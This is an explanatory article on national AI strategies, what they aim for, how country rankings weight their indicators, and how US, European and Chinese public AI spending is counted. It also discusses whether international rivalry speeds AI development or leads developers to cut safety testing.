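# National AI strategies, universities and the AI race: public investment, the speed of progress and the cost to safety

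## What national AI strategies are and who is said to be racing

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out goals, and sometimes funding, deadlines and the bodies responsible. Canada published the first in March 2017, and by the end of 2025 about 95 countries had followed. Over the same period, governments have come to describe AI as a contest that a country can win or lose, and universities have had to compete with everyone else for researchers, chips and grants. Two widespread beliefs are that this rivalry brings powerful AI sooner and that it tempts the competitors to neglect safety.

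Surveys define a national AI strategy differently. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts any document that is strictly about AI and covers a whole country. This includes an "action plan" but excludes a general digital strategy or a defence ministry's AI plan. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), counts only coordinated policies with the clear objective of increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its harms. The United States did not meet this definition in 2018, although its military was funding a great deal of AI research. Whether a country has a strategy evidently doesn't show whether it is strong in AI.

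The oldest tool in national AI strategies is research funding, in the form of grants, professorships and institutes. South Korea's early plan, for example, provided for five research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 specialists. Governments can also provide public compute, which is computing power that they pay for, wholly or partly, and offer to chosen users such as researchers. They can subsidise companies too. One Chinese form of subsidy is the government guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that steers capital into favoured industries. Governments can also buy AI themselves, and Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, urge them to use procurement to bring AI into a few priority sectors. Training increases the supply of skilled people at home, while immigration rules help determine how many come from abroad.

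Regulation can speed up or slow down AI development. In January 2025 the US president rescinded earlier AI directives to remove barriers for companies. In August 2025 the European Union began requiring makers of general-purpose models to assess risks and disclose information. Policies also differ in how quickly they produce results. A new doctoral programme needs years to produce its first researcher, whereas a change in visa rules can take effect within months, so a study that looks for results too early may miss them.

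### From Canada's first plan to 95 countries

Canada's strategy began as an attempt to stop companies from hiring students and professors away from Canadian universities, mostly to the United States. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* reports that university administrators and business executives lobbied together for public money. The March 2017 budget provided C$125 million. According to the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), CIFAR was to run the programme, pay for research chairs and graduate training, and encourage the main centres in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton to work together.

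China's cabinet, the State Council, took a different tone in the plan it issued in July 2017. It called AI "the new focus of international competition" (*A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, translated by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, 2023) and argued that developed countries were already trying to seize the initiative. *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (China Justice Observer, 2017) summarises the plan's three targets: China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.

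By November 2018 Dutton had listed 18 strategies. Nine were fully funded, meaning that the government announced specific policies and money together. The sums ranged from under US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea, with France close behind at €1.5 billion. The other nine, including China's, were guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy and committed no funds. But Dutton classified each strategy as its government first announced it, and by the time of the survey China had already announced a US$2 billion AI park for up to 400 companies. The split is therefore a poor guide to what governments went on to spend.

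Faveri and Bhasin counted 49 countries with a national AI strategy at the end of 2020, 68 two years later and 95 at the end of 2025, when another 30 were preparing one. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Newer entrants include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Jamaica. Stanford HAI cautions that such counts measure intent rather than progress. Governments that started early have been rewriting their plans, and Faveri and Bhasin find that the newer versions give more weight to access to computing power, control over data, safety and the supply of skilled people.

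### Compute, the frontier, capacity and sovereignty

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, can occupy thousands of chips for months. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, and training consists largely of such calculations. People therefore often count compute in GPUs, but they measure a single training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

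A frontier model, by the simplest of several competing definitions, is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also lists definitions that require dangerous capabilities, and legal ones that set a threshold of training compute. Legislators like thresholds because a regulator can check them, but they are becoming somewhat less useful because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total. The simplest definition also has a drawback, because the frontier moves and a country that only matches last year's best model is still behind.

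AI capacity means the computers, data, researchers, money and institutions that let a country or university build and use AI. These depend on one another, because GPUs are of little use without engineers to run them, and good researchers without GPUs tend to leave for places that have them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, therefore advises governments planning national compute to consider whether people have the skills and access to use it and how well it would withstand a disruption, as well as how much is available. It also warns of obstacles to measuring and comparing national compute.

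AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own decisions about the AI it builds, uses and regulates. Stanford HAI divides it into five layers: infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. Part of the worry behind the term is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports growing concern about this even among US allies. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. Few states could afford that. Britain's plan, for instance, combines publicly owned computing with privately owned machines in Britain and capacity abroad through partners. Kerry and Mishra doubt that full-stack sovereignty is even desirable, because countries that build their own stacks risk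 duplicating work and creating incompatible standards.

### Who competes, and for what

"The AI race" usually refers to the United States and China. Chatham House compared their motives with those of 16 middle powers and the European Union, and concluded that only the two superpowers seek to dominate frontier AI. The rest want national security, economic growth, better public services, diplomatic leverage or AI that fits their languages and values. Yet "become an AI leader" is a goal in 59 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded. The two findings are consistent if most governments hope to lead in something narrower than frontier models. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and applications by 2030, and Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia each want to be a leading hub.

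There is also a contest over whose AI the rest of the world will use. Jane Munga, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that Washington is racing China to build the most advanced AI and missing this second race, in which African developers choose models by price, access and how much control they keep. Other countries can benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates, which both had courted for its cheap electricity and public wealth, moved closer to the United States and secured the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre project of the American company OpenAI.

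Regions within a country compete for institutes, companies and data centres. Canada's government had to satisfy three established AI centres, so its strategy supports an institute in each. US states also set different rules for AI companies. In 2025 Montana passed a law protecting the right to own and use computing resources, and California required developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols.

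Universities compete with one another for professors, doctoral students, grants and time on shared machines. One university's gain is often another's loss, at least at first, because a professor who moves leaves a gap. Universities compete with companies on less equal terms. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and few independent researchers can hope to repeat such work. Governments need some of the same people, to test models and write sensible rules, and some of the same chips. They are also the companies' customers and partners. Private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing, and much of what governments call national infrastructure is a joint project with firms such as Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

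### Two claims about racing

Racing dynamics are the pressure to move faster, or to take more risk, because a rival might get there first. This definition covers two separate causal claims, that rivalry pushes competitors to move faster and that it pushes them to take more risk.

The first claim is that rivalry brings AI sooner. Its supporters reason that a rival's progress makes standing still riskier, so governments release money, universities hire and companies build. With more people and machines working on the same problems, someone solves them earlier. Economists have studied a version of this since the 1970s in models of patent races, where firms spend on research to reach a prize before the others, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies that approach to AI. Political leaders often assume that rivalry has this effect. In November 2025 the US president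 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The administration compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

Whether rivalry speeds up AI as a whole depends on what would have happened without it. A government may present spending as part of a race when it would have spent the money anyway. A company that hires a professor from Toronto may get results earlier but delay those of the laboratory the professor left. If ten countries each train a similar model, they spend ten times as much as one would, perhaps without advancing the frontier at all. Rivalry speeds up overall progress only if it adds effort or puts existing effort to better use, and counting strategies or GPUs cannot show whether it does.

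The second claim is that rivalry leads actors to neglect safety. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to incentives. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its developers, particularly if it believes other countries have no comparable measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how developers and states can value safety but still fear that going slowly would leave them behind, so they make individually sensible choices that together produce less safety than all of them would prefer. In the extreme case, a "race to the bottom", competitors keep cutting precautions to gain an advantage.

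A developer's incentive to be careful depends on who would bear the damage from a disaster. Suppose that skipping a round of tests raises a developer's chance of being first by ten percentage points and the chance of a disaster by one point. If the damage would fall on that developer alone, this is a private risk, and the developer has every reason to weigh it properly. A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that falls on everyone, whoever causes it, so the developer leaves most of the damage out of its calculation. A careful developer also remains exposed to whatever its rivals do, so it loses the lead and is still only partly protected.

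There are serious reasons to doubt that the effect is general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself notes that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, because they fear a backlash from the public and regulators. On that view, a company can compete hard and still test carefully, because an accident would harm it more than a delay.

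Racing could speed up AI development, and it could make AI less safe, but either claim could be true without the other. Rivals might attract new money and spend part of it on testing, so that AI arrives sooner and is no less safe. They might also match each other's cuts to testing, yet finish no earlier than before because they duplicated each other's work. The two claims are linked when a laboratory has a fixed number of staff and chips, because any it moves to speeding up development must come from other work, possibly safety.

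"Safety" here means work to lower the risk of large-scale harm, which could come from misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, from malfunction, or from systems that come to operate outside anyone's control. It includes testing before release, to find out what a model can do and how it tends to behave; safeguards, such as refusing to help with weapons; and oversight, the ability of people inside and outside a company to watch a system, correct it and shut it down. This fairly narrow definition leaves out privacy, discrimination and the effects on jobs, which also matter but raise different questions about competition.

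Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Strategy documents and rankings show what governments intend and how observers rate them, while budgets and inventories of machines show what governments paid for and own. Statistical studies can test whether a policy or a rival's move had any effect. Some compare the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period (difference-in-differences), and the more convincing ones use an outside event that affected only some of several similar groups (a natural experiment). Researchers also use mathematical models to work out what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions, and experiments to observe what people or AI models do in a simplified race. The record of governments and companies shows how they behaved under real pressure.

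## What strategy documents and country rankings show

The texts of national AI strategies do not fit the three models that commentators often sort them into: an American one built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Antoine and Chalmers found this in *How countries write their AI futures*, which the LSE Business Review published in May 2026.

Antoine and Chalmers scored national AI strategies on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used the latest flagship strategy from each of the 56 countries that had one in x.Machina, a policy database they co-founded. Two strategies can score alike even if they use different words, because the method does not count keywords. They combined the scores into two summary measures. "Governance orientation" weighs a text's language about ethics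 and regulation against its language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight a text gives to delivery, which covers growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Both measures include growth and innovation, so they are not independent. This affects the pair's map of countries more than their country groups, because they formed the groups from all eight scores.

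The strategies fall into four clusters. The largest leans towards ethics and regulation and includes France and Germany, but also Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Canada and Mexico. The United States is in a growth-oriented cluster, where the three-model account would predict Britain and Australia but not Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Italy and Sweden, which are also in it. China is in a third cluster with India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, whose strategies combine economic and public-sector themes in much the same way. The last cluster contains five countries, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose strategies touch only lightly on any of the themes.

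A country can change cluster without changing its policy if researchers score a different document. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers scored the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which covers the whole field. If they had scored the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are thinner and have a narrower purpose, the country's position would have been different. The result also depends on the themes researchers choose. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, grouped countries by rating six attributes of each strategy, such as data management, as high, medium or low.

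The scores measure how much a document emphasizes a theme, and a high score may not reveal which side the document takes. The American plan belongs to a cluster whose label mentions climate, yet the plan includes a promise to reject "radical climate dogma". The label describes the cluster as a whole. The study is good evidence that the three blocs are a poor guide to what governments write, but weaker evidence about how governments will regulate.

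### What the main plans aim for

The plans of seven leading governments, as they stood in late 2026, set the following aims and rely on the following instruments.

| Government and plan | Stated aim | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Global dominance in AI | Less regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems |
| China: "AI Plus" initiative (August 2025) and 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) | AI devices and agents in use at a rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 | Adoption programmes in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government |
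| European Union: AI Continent plan (April 2025) and Apply AI strategy (October 2025) | A leading place in AI, with wide use by companies and public bodies | Shared supercomputing centres ("AI factories"), programmes for particular industries |
| United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | To be a maker of AI as well as a user | Twentyfold growth in public compute by 2030, special zones for data centres, use in public services |
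| South Korea: government programme since 2025 | A place among the world's top three AI powers | Public purchases of GPUs, support for Korean-built models, a general AI law |
| India: IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | AI made in India that serves Indian needs | Subsidised GPUs, public datasets, models for Indian languages, training |
| UAE: National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 | World leadership in AI by 2031 | Use in government and chosen industries, training, recruitment of foreign firms and researchers |

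The countries' aims can't all be checked in the same way. South Korea's success depends on its place in a ranking, and therefore on who compiles it. Whether China meets its adoption targets will depend on what officials count as an AI agent in use. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, a review of such plans by Singapore's Civil Service College, says the UAE also wants to be known as an "AI destination", but no statistic would settle whether it had succeeded.

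The seven governments' policy instruments overlap more than their aims. Most of the governments intend to supply or attract computing power, and all of them want their own public services to use AI. They differ more clearly over who should lead. The United States mostly removes obstacles for private companies, while China sets adoption targets and expects ministries, provinces and firms to meet them. Smaller states have to choose where to compete. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a study by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes Singapore as concentrating on niches where it can keep an advantage. France has taken on a much wider range of goals and spread responsibility for them across existing bodies.

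### Do the documents describe a race?

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's web page about the American plan, opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The reason given is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. On the day he released the plan, the president signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of what the administration calls the American AI technology stack, meaning chips, models and applications sold together.

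AI Plus, by contrast, is mostly about putting AI to use in factories, laboratories, hospitals, shops and government offices. Its headline targets measure domestic adoption and do not mention overtaking other countries. China's leaders described AI as a field of international competition in 2017, and there is little reason to think they have changed their minds. But someone who read only the 2025 text would conclude that Beijing's main worry was slow adoption. The European plans are mixed. The Apply AI strategy is largely about use, although the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over.

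The most detailed study of this question covers an earlier set of texts. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise their analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. The papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021. They asked whether the texts fit the idea of an arms race, in which unified states seek security, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the technology is a weapon. On all these points the fit was poor:

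- The authors of the papers moved back and forth between treating AI as a contest with one winner and as something from which everyone could gain.
- They described networks of ministries, companies and universities rather than single national actors.
- They wanted growth and status as well as security.
- They seldom presented AI as a weapon, and kept its meaning open enough to serve many national purposes.

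Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", which allows for competition and cooperation at once. The three still differ markedly. American officials mostly measured success by their lead over others. The EU usually favoured cooperation under common rules but reserved the right to respond if others threatened its values.

They argue that the phrase "arms race" is inaccurate, and that using it could start a real one. Politicians may use the phrase to defend a leading position or draw attention to a gap in skills, and researchers and companies appeal to national pride to win funding. Officials in the rival country hear this as a statement of intent and speed up their own programme. Officials in the first country then see that acceleration as proof that they were right to worry. Schmid and colleagues cite Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for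 Strategic Advantage* (2018) for the warning that the race framing may lead people to put speed ahead of safety and ethics.

Others reply that the rivalry is real and that softer language would not end it. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* (2024) argues that Britain and its allies must lead so that autocracies such as China do not gain a significant advantage in such an important field. Someone who holds this view can accept that the arms-race metaphor is crude, because their concern is that the other side is building chips and models and would continue even if Western ministers stopped talking about a race. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, also takes competition between states for granted and asks which of them has the civil service to turn computing power and talent into results.

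The two camps disagree mainly about how a rival would respond. Calmer language could slow both countries if China's programme depends heavily on what the US government says, but it would achieve little if the programme follows from China's own economic plans. AI Plus gives some support to the second possibility, since a government with an ageing workforce has reasons to automate regardless of what the United States does. This does not settle the question, because officials may leave their strategic motives out of a public document. The American text does not settle it either, because a plan could use the same words whether it accurately described an existing race or helped to start one.

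The Bennett School (2026), a school of public policy at Cambridge, calls the race metaphor actively harmful to middle powers, because it turns an interest in sovereign AI into a choice between Washington and Beijing. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured items consists of components, so hardly any country makes advanced technology alone. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) frames the race as one to deploy AI. It argues that Britain and Canada will not win a race to build ever larger models, but that a model close to the leading ones is good enough for the great majority of purposes, and what counts is how widely a country uses it.

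### How country rankings work

Rankings appear to offer a firmer answer to who is ahead. Their makers collect dozens of indicators, such as research papers, private investment and data-centre capacity, and convert them to a common scale, typically 0 to 100. They group the indicators into themes, often called pillars, and take a weighted average:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a country's score on one pillar, and each w is the weight the makers give that pillar. The weights add up to 1. They cannot be measured, because they express a judgement about what matters.

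Suppose an index has only two pillars, research and infrastructure. Country A scores 80 on research and 40 on infrastructure, and Country B scores 55 and 60. If research counts for 60% of the total, A gets 64 points and B gets 57. If research counts for 30%, A gets 52 and B gets 58.5. The order reverses although nothing has changed in either country. A leads whenever research counts for more than about 44% of the total, so an expert panel that lowered the weight from 50% to 40% would put B first.

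The three best-known indexes also measure different things. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, measures how well a government can use AI to benefit its public. The latest edition of its index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars, from policy capacity to resilience. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares the level of AI activity in 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 42 indicators in eight pillars. An expert panel provided the default weights, which any user can change. Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranked 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Fattorini and colleagues counted 122 indicators in its index, some as broad as total public spending on research.

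| Index and edition | Top places |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition (corrected January 2026) | United States, France, United Kingdom, Netherlands, South Korea; China 8th |
| Stanford, 2025 edition (data for 2024) | United States, China, India, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Tortoise, 2024 edition | United States, China, Singapore |

All three rankings put the United States first, but they agree on little else. Some of the other places in Stanford's ranking mean little. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59, while South Korea (17.24) and the United Kingdom (16.64) are only 0.6 points apart. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), which used data for 2023, put the United Kingdom third. The next edition, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues' *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025),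 revised the set of indicators and put it sixth for the same year, so the fall of three places came entirely from Stanford's changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says another update is planned by the end of 2026.

China moved even further in the Oxford index, from 23rd to 8th in one year. But Oxford Insights changed the index that year from measuring readiness to use AI in public services to measuring something broader, so the jump does not measure a year of Chinese progress. Iida and colleagues think even eighth place understates China's strength, because outsiders have little information about its government projects. China scores 49 for public-sector adoption, against 97 for France. The ranking also depends on the weights, since a plain average of the six pillar scores would drop China to 12th and lift Denmark from 11th to 5th. The official formula evidently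 gives more weight to some pillars than to others, probably including infrastructure and the development of AI, where China does well and Denmark is weaker.

Chinese officials have their own index, produced by the state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University. According to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a report in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the latest edition gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, with every other country at least 20 points further back. The institute puts the gap between the two leaders at 22.02 points for 2023, 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. In Stanford's figures for 2024, the gap is 41.65. The scales differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but the contest looks close only on the Chinese index. The institute's yearly count also suggests that at least part of the Chinese state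 measures China's progress against the United States, even if the language of AI Plus implies otherwise.

Rankings and strategies are less independent than they seem, because some indexes count the strategy documents towards a country's score. Fattorini and colleagues list national strategies among the things that Stanford's policy pillar tracks. In the Oxford index, Egypt and Serbia both score a perfect 100 for policy capacity, which covers a clear national vision, resources and international cooperation. Switzerland scores 39 but is far ahead of both in infrastructure and AI development, and ranks 26th overall, compared with 40th for Serbia and 52nd for Egypt. The UAE, whose strategy contains little on any theme in Antoine and Chalmers' analysis, has one of the highest scores in the world for public-sector adoption.

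### Hungary's plan, checked goal by goal

A strategy records what a government intended when it published it. Learning what followed requires checking the promises one at a time. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) does this for Hungary's 2020 strategy. Ferenczy, a student at a Budapest college, chose 22 of the strategy's 71 goals, favouring those specific enough to check, and compared them with public records as of February 2025. He also interviewed a government adviser on AI and spoke with the president of the AI Coalition, the body of companies, universities and ministries that helped write the strategy.

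Hungary turned some of its goals into working services. It promised a supercomputer able to perform five thousand trillion operations a second by March 2022, and had one running by the end of that year. A government chatbot handled nearly a million enquiries, and funding for a centre to support AI start-ups came six months early. But Ferenczy found no website or publication from a planned centre for AI regulation and ethics, and could not establish whether a campaign to train 100,000 people had reached its target. After the campaign's web address lapsed, a gambling company took it over and kept the site's old design.

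Ferenczy found published funding figures for only 11 of the 22 goals, with a total of about €4.65 billion. Smart electricity grids, a digital identity system and health-service IT make up some 98% of it. Not all of this can reasonably be called AI investment, and the figure for smart grids, the largest item, is also overstated. It includes HUF 570 billion (about €1.4 billion) from the energy company E.ON, and it counts an EU grant of HUF 41 billion twice, once on its own and once within the project budget it helps to fund. The other eight goals come to about €124 million, of which some €29 million went on irrigation at a state stud farm. The national AI laboratory received about €23 million.

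Ferenczy blames much of the uneven delivery on changes in government. The ministry in charge of the strategy became another ministry in 2022, and its minister resigned within months. The government then abolished the new ministry and split its AI duties among several others. The strategy called for a review every two years, but nobody had published one by early 2025. The coalition's president told Ferenczy that no single body had the authority to make ministries cooperate, but the government adviser said the division of duties had not weakened the work. He gave more weight to the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis, which had pushed AI down the list of priorities.

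Singapore is the model in this comparison. It published a strategy in 2019 and replaced it in 2023, and the same minister remained responsible through several reorganisations. The first strategy had five national projects, each with milestones for 2022, 2025 and 2030, whereas most of Hungary's deadlines fell in the first two or three years. Ferenczy traced about €1.78 billion of Singaporean spending, well under half the Hungarian total, mostly because the Hungarian figure includes so much non-AI spending. He did not check whether Singapore had met its goals, so the study compares Hungary's results with Singapore's plans. Checking Singapore's current strategy would be harder, because most of its goals have no deadline.

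## What governments spend and what computing it has bought

Public spending on AI is no easier to total for larger countries than it was for Hungary, because few governments have a budget line called AI and announced money may never be spent. Spending records are still better evidence of commitment than strategies, since signing a contract leaves a government with less money for other things. The 2026 AI Index has one of the fullest collections of these records because Stanford HAI examined individual awards in the United States and Europe instead of adding up announcements.

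### How the AI Index counts public money

For the United States, Stanford HAI adds up obligations, which are agencies' binding promises to pay, made after Congress approves a budget and before the money is paid out. The total includes grants, most of which fund research; contracts for goods and services; and Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs), which are flexible deals outside the ordinary purchasing rules that agencies often use for prototypes. Because an award may run for years before it involves AI, Stanford HAI counts only the obligations made after AI first appears in the award's record.

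On this basis, the US government committed about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Grants account for $15.9 billion, contracts for $3.9 billion and OTAs for about $650 million. The government committed nearly three-quarters of the money from 2022 to 2024, including $5.9 billion in 2024.

Most of this is research funding, with grants making up 86% of the 2024 total. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, accounted for 42% of grants, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 38%. The median grant over the whole period was $304,000, which might pay a few researchers for a year or two but would not buy a large computer. The health department's share has risen steeply since 2020, and some of the increase may come from medical researchers who use AI as a tool rather than work on AI itself. Contracts and OTAs came to $810 million in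 2024, and the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of that.

For Europe, Stanford HAI adds up contract awards from public procurement databases. The total is about $3.7 billion over the same 12 years, including $1.6 billion for the United Kingdom, $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France. It excludes grants because there is no systematic data on them for European countries.

Many European awards are also counted at their maximum value, not the amount spent. Under a framework agreement, a public body fixes terms and a maximum budget, then places orders over several years. If a ministry signs a framework with a limit of €40 million and eventually orders €10 million of work, the European total still rises by €40 million. This makes the total too high, but the missing grants probably lower it by more, since grants make up 78% of the American total.

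The United States and Europe spend almost the same amount on contracts, at $3.9 billion and $3.7 billion. The US total of $20.4 billion is five and a half times the European figure, but it includes spending other than contracts. None of these figures includes tax breaks, loans or the wages of researchers whom governments employ directly.

### Comparing like with like

Stanford HAI describes American public investment in AI as modest and compares the $20.4 billion invested over 12 years with the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025. The 12-year public total is 7% of that single year of private investment. Public investment in 2024 alone was $5.9 billion, or about 2% of the private figure for 2025. If private investment grew between 2024 and 2025, the percentage for 2024 was above 2%.

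Contract spending in 2024 allows a rough comparison among countries if American grants are excluded. The per-person figures below assume populations of about 340 million for the United States, 69 million for the United Kingdom and 84 million for Germany.

| Country and type of spending, 2024 | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States, contracts | $690 million | $2.00 |
| United States, contracts and OTAs | $810 million | $2.40 |
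| United Kingdom, contracts | $454 million | $6.60 |
| Germany, contracts | $207 million | $2.50 |
| United States, including grants | $5.9 billion | $17.20 |

Britain appears to spend more than three times as much per person as the United States, but the two figures measure different things. The British figure covers awards, many of which are maximum amounts, while the American contract figure covers obligations, which are funds the government has legally committed. If British agencies end up ordering less than about a third of what they signed for in 2024, Britain's lead will disappear.

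The choice of year matters just as much. British awards fell from roughly $600 million in 2021 to only $80 million in 2022, a change that a few large frameworks could explain. On the 2022 figures, Britain would have spent about $1.20 per person and the United States about $1.75, putting the United States ahead of Britain instead of behind it. About 40% of Germany's 12-year total also fell in a single year, 2024. The safest reading is that all three governments buy AI on a similar scale for their size. The last row of the table has no European counterpart, so the figures cannot show which government spends the most on AI overall.

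### Why China's total is uncertain

The AI Index has no spending total for China, and the other available figures do not add up to a total. Public money reaches Chinese AI companies through investment funds, compute vouchers, research budgets, bank loans and local bonds, nearly all of which also serve other industries.

Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that China's government guidance funds amassed commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan, about $1.1 trillion, over two decades. A national fund typically invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds. These smaller funds, usually run by private managers, buy shares in companies.

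The 7.7 trillion yuan covers 2,178 funds across every industry the government favours, from electric cars to telecommunications. Without partnerships that build infrastructure, the total is 6.44 trillion. Both totals are committed capital, which investors have promised but may not have paid in. The compilers used each fund's registered capital, which could count some money twice. For example, a 100-billion-yuan national venture fund set up three regional funds with registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, and a list that included both levels could count the same money in the national fund and again in a regional one.

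Wang puts the share that went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023 at nearly a quarter. An estimate of this kind counts all the money invested in companies classed as AI companies, even if most of it pays for a factory, and a broader definition of an AI company raises the share. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of government fund. Among AI firms that received both government and private venture money, 71% received the government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of their work, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. A total for public money alone would therefore miss the private investment that followed, but including that investment would overstate what the state paid.

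A quarter of 7.7 trillion yuan is about 1.9 trillion, or $270 billion. That is a poor estimate of spending, because it applies a share of money invested to a total of money promised. It is about 30 times the low figure, which is the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the fund that two ministries created specifically for AI in January 2025. Even the high figure, spread evenly over 24 years, is about $11 billion a year, roughly twice what the US government obligated in 2024.

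Buying shares also differs from giving a grant because a fund may recover its money, sometimes under a contractual right. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause. Public money invested with such a clause resembles a loan, because the company must buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on the stock market.

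The other channels are no easier to add up, as the sums below suggest.

| Channel | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, to the end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion yuan committed | All favoured industries |
| National chip fund, three rounds from 2014 to 2024 | 687 billion yuan | Semiconductors, including AI chips |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI companies, from computing to robots |
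| Government science budget, 2025 | 1.24 trillion yuan | All science and technology |
| Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms, end of 2024 | 3.27 trillion yuan outstanding | All technologies |
| Shanghai's compute vouchers | 600 million yuan | Rental of AI computing |

The figures for bank loans and the science budget come from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Borrowers must repay the loans, so the public subsidy is only the discount on the interest plus any losses that a state bank absorbs. If official pressure lowers the average rate by one percentage point, the subsidy is about 33 billion yuan a year across all technologies, a hundredth of the headline loan figure. AI spending is hard to separate out in local bonds too, because they can pay for data centres along with other construction.

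Compute vouchers are the channel with the clearest link to AI. Local governments give small companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting time in a local data centre, up to 80% in Shanghai. Chengdu started its scheme in 2023 and later pledged 100 million yuan for research institutions, and the province of Shandong set aside 30 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Together with Shanghai's 600 million, that is about $100 million, a small amount compared with the funds. The vouchers help to fill existing data centres, some of which were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

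China's public and private money are also hard to tell apart. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the country's leading technology companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Their list combines private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent with the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls. State-owned investors also supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture capital funds in 2024. An American-style split between public and private investment would therefore depend heavily on which investors the analyst counted as public, and any claim that either government outspends the other needs a definition of government spending.

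### What lies behind the announcements

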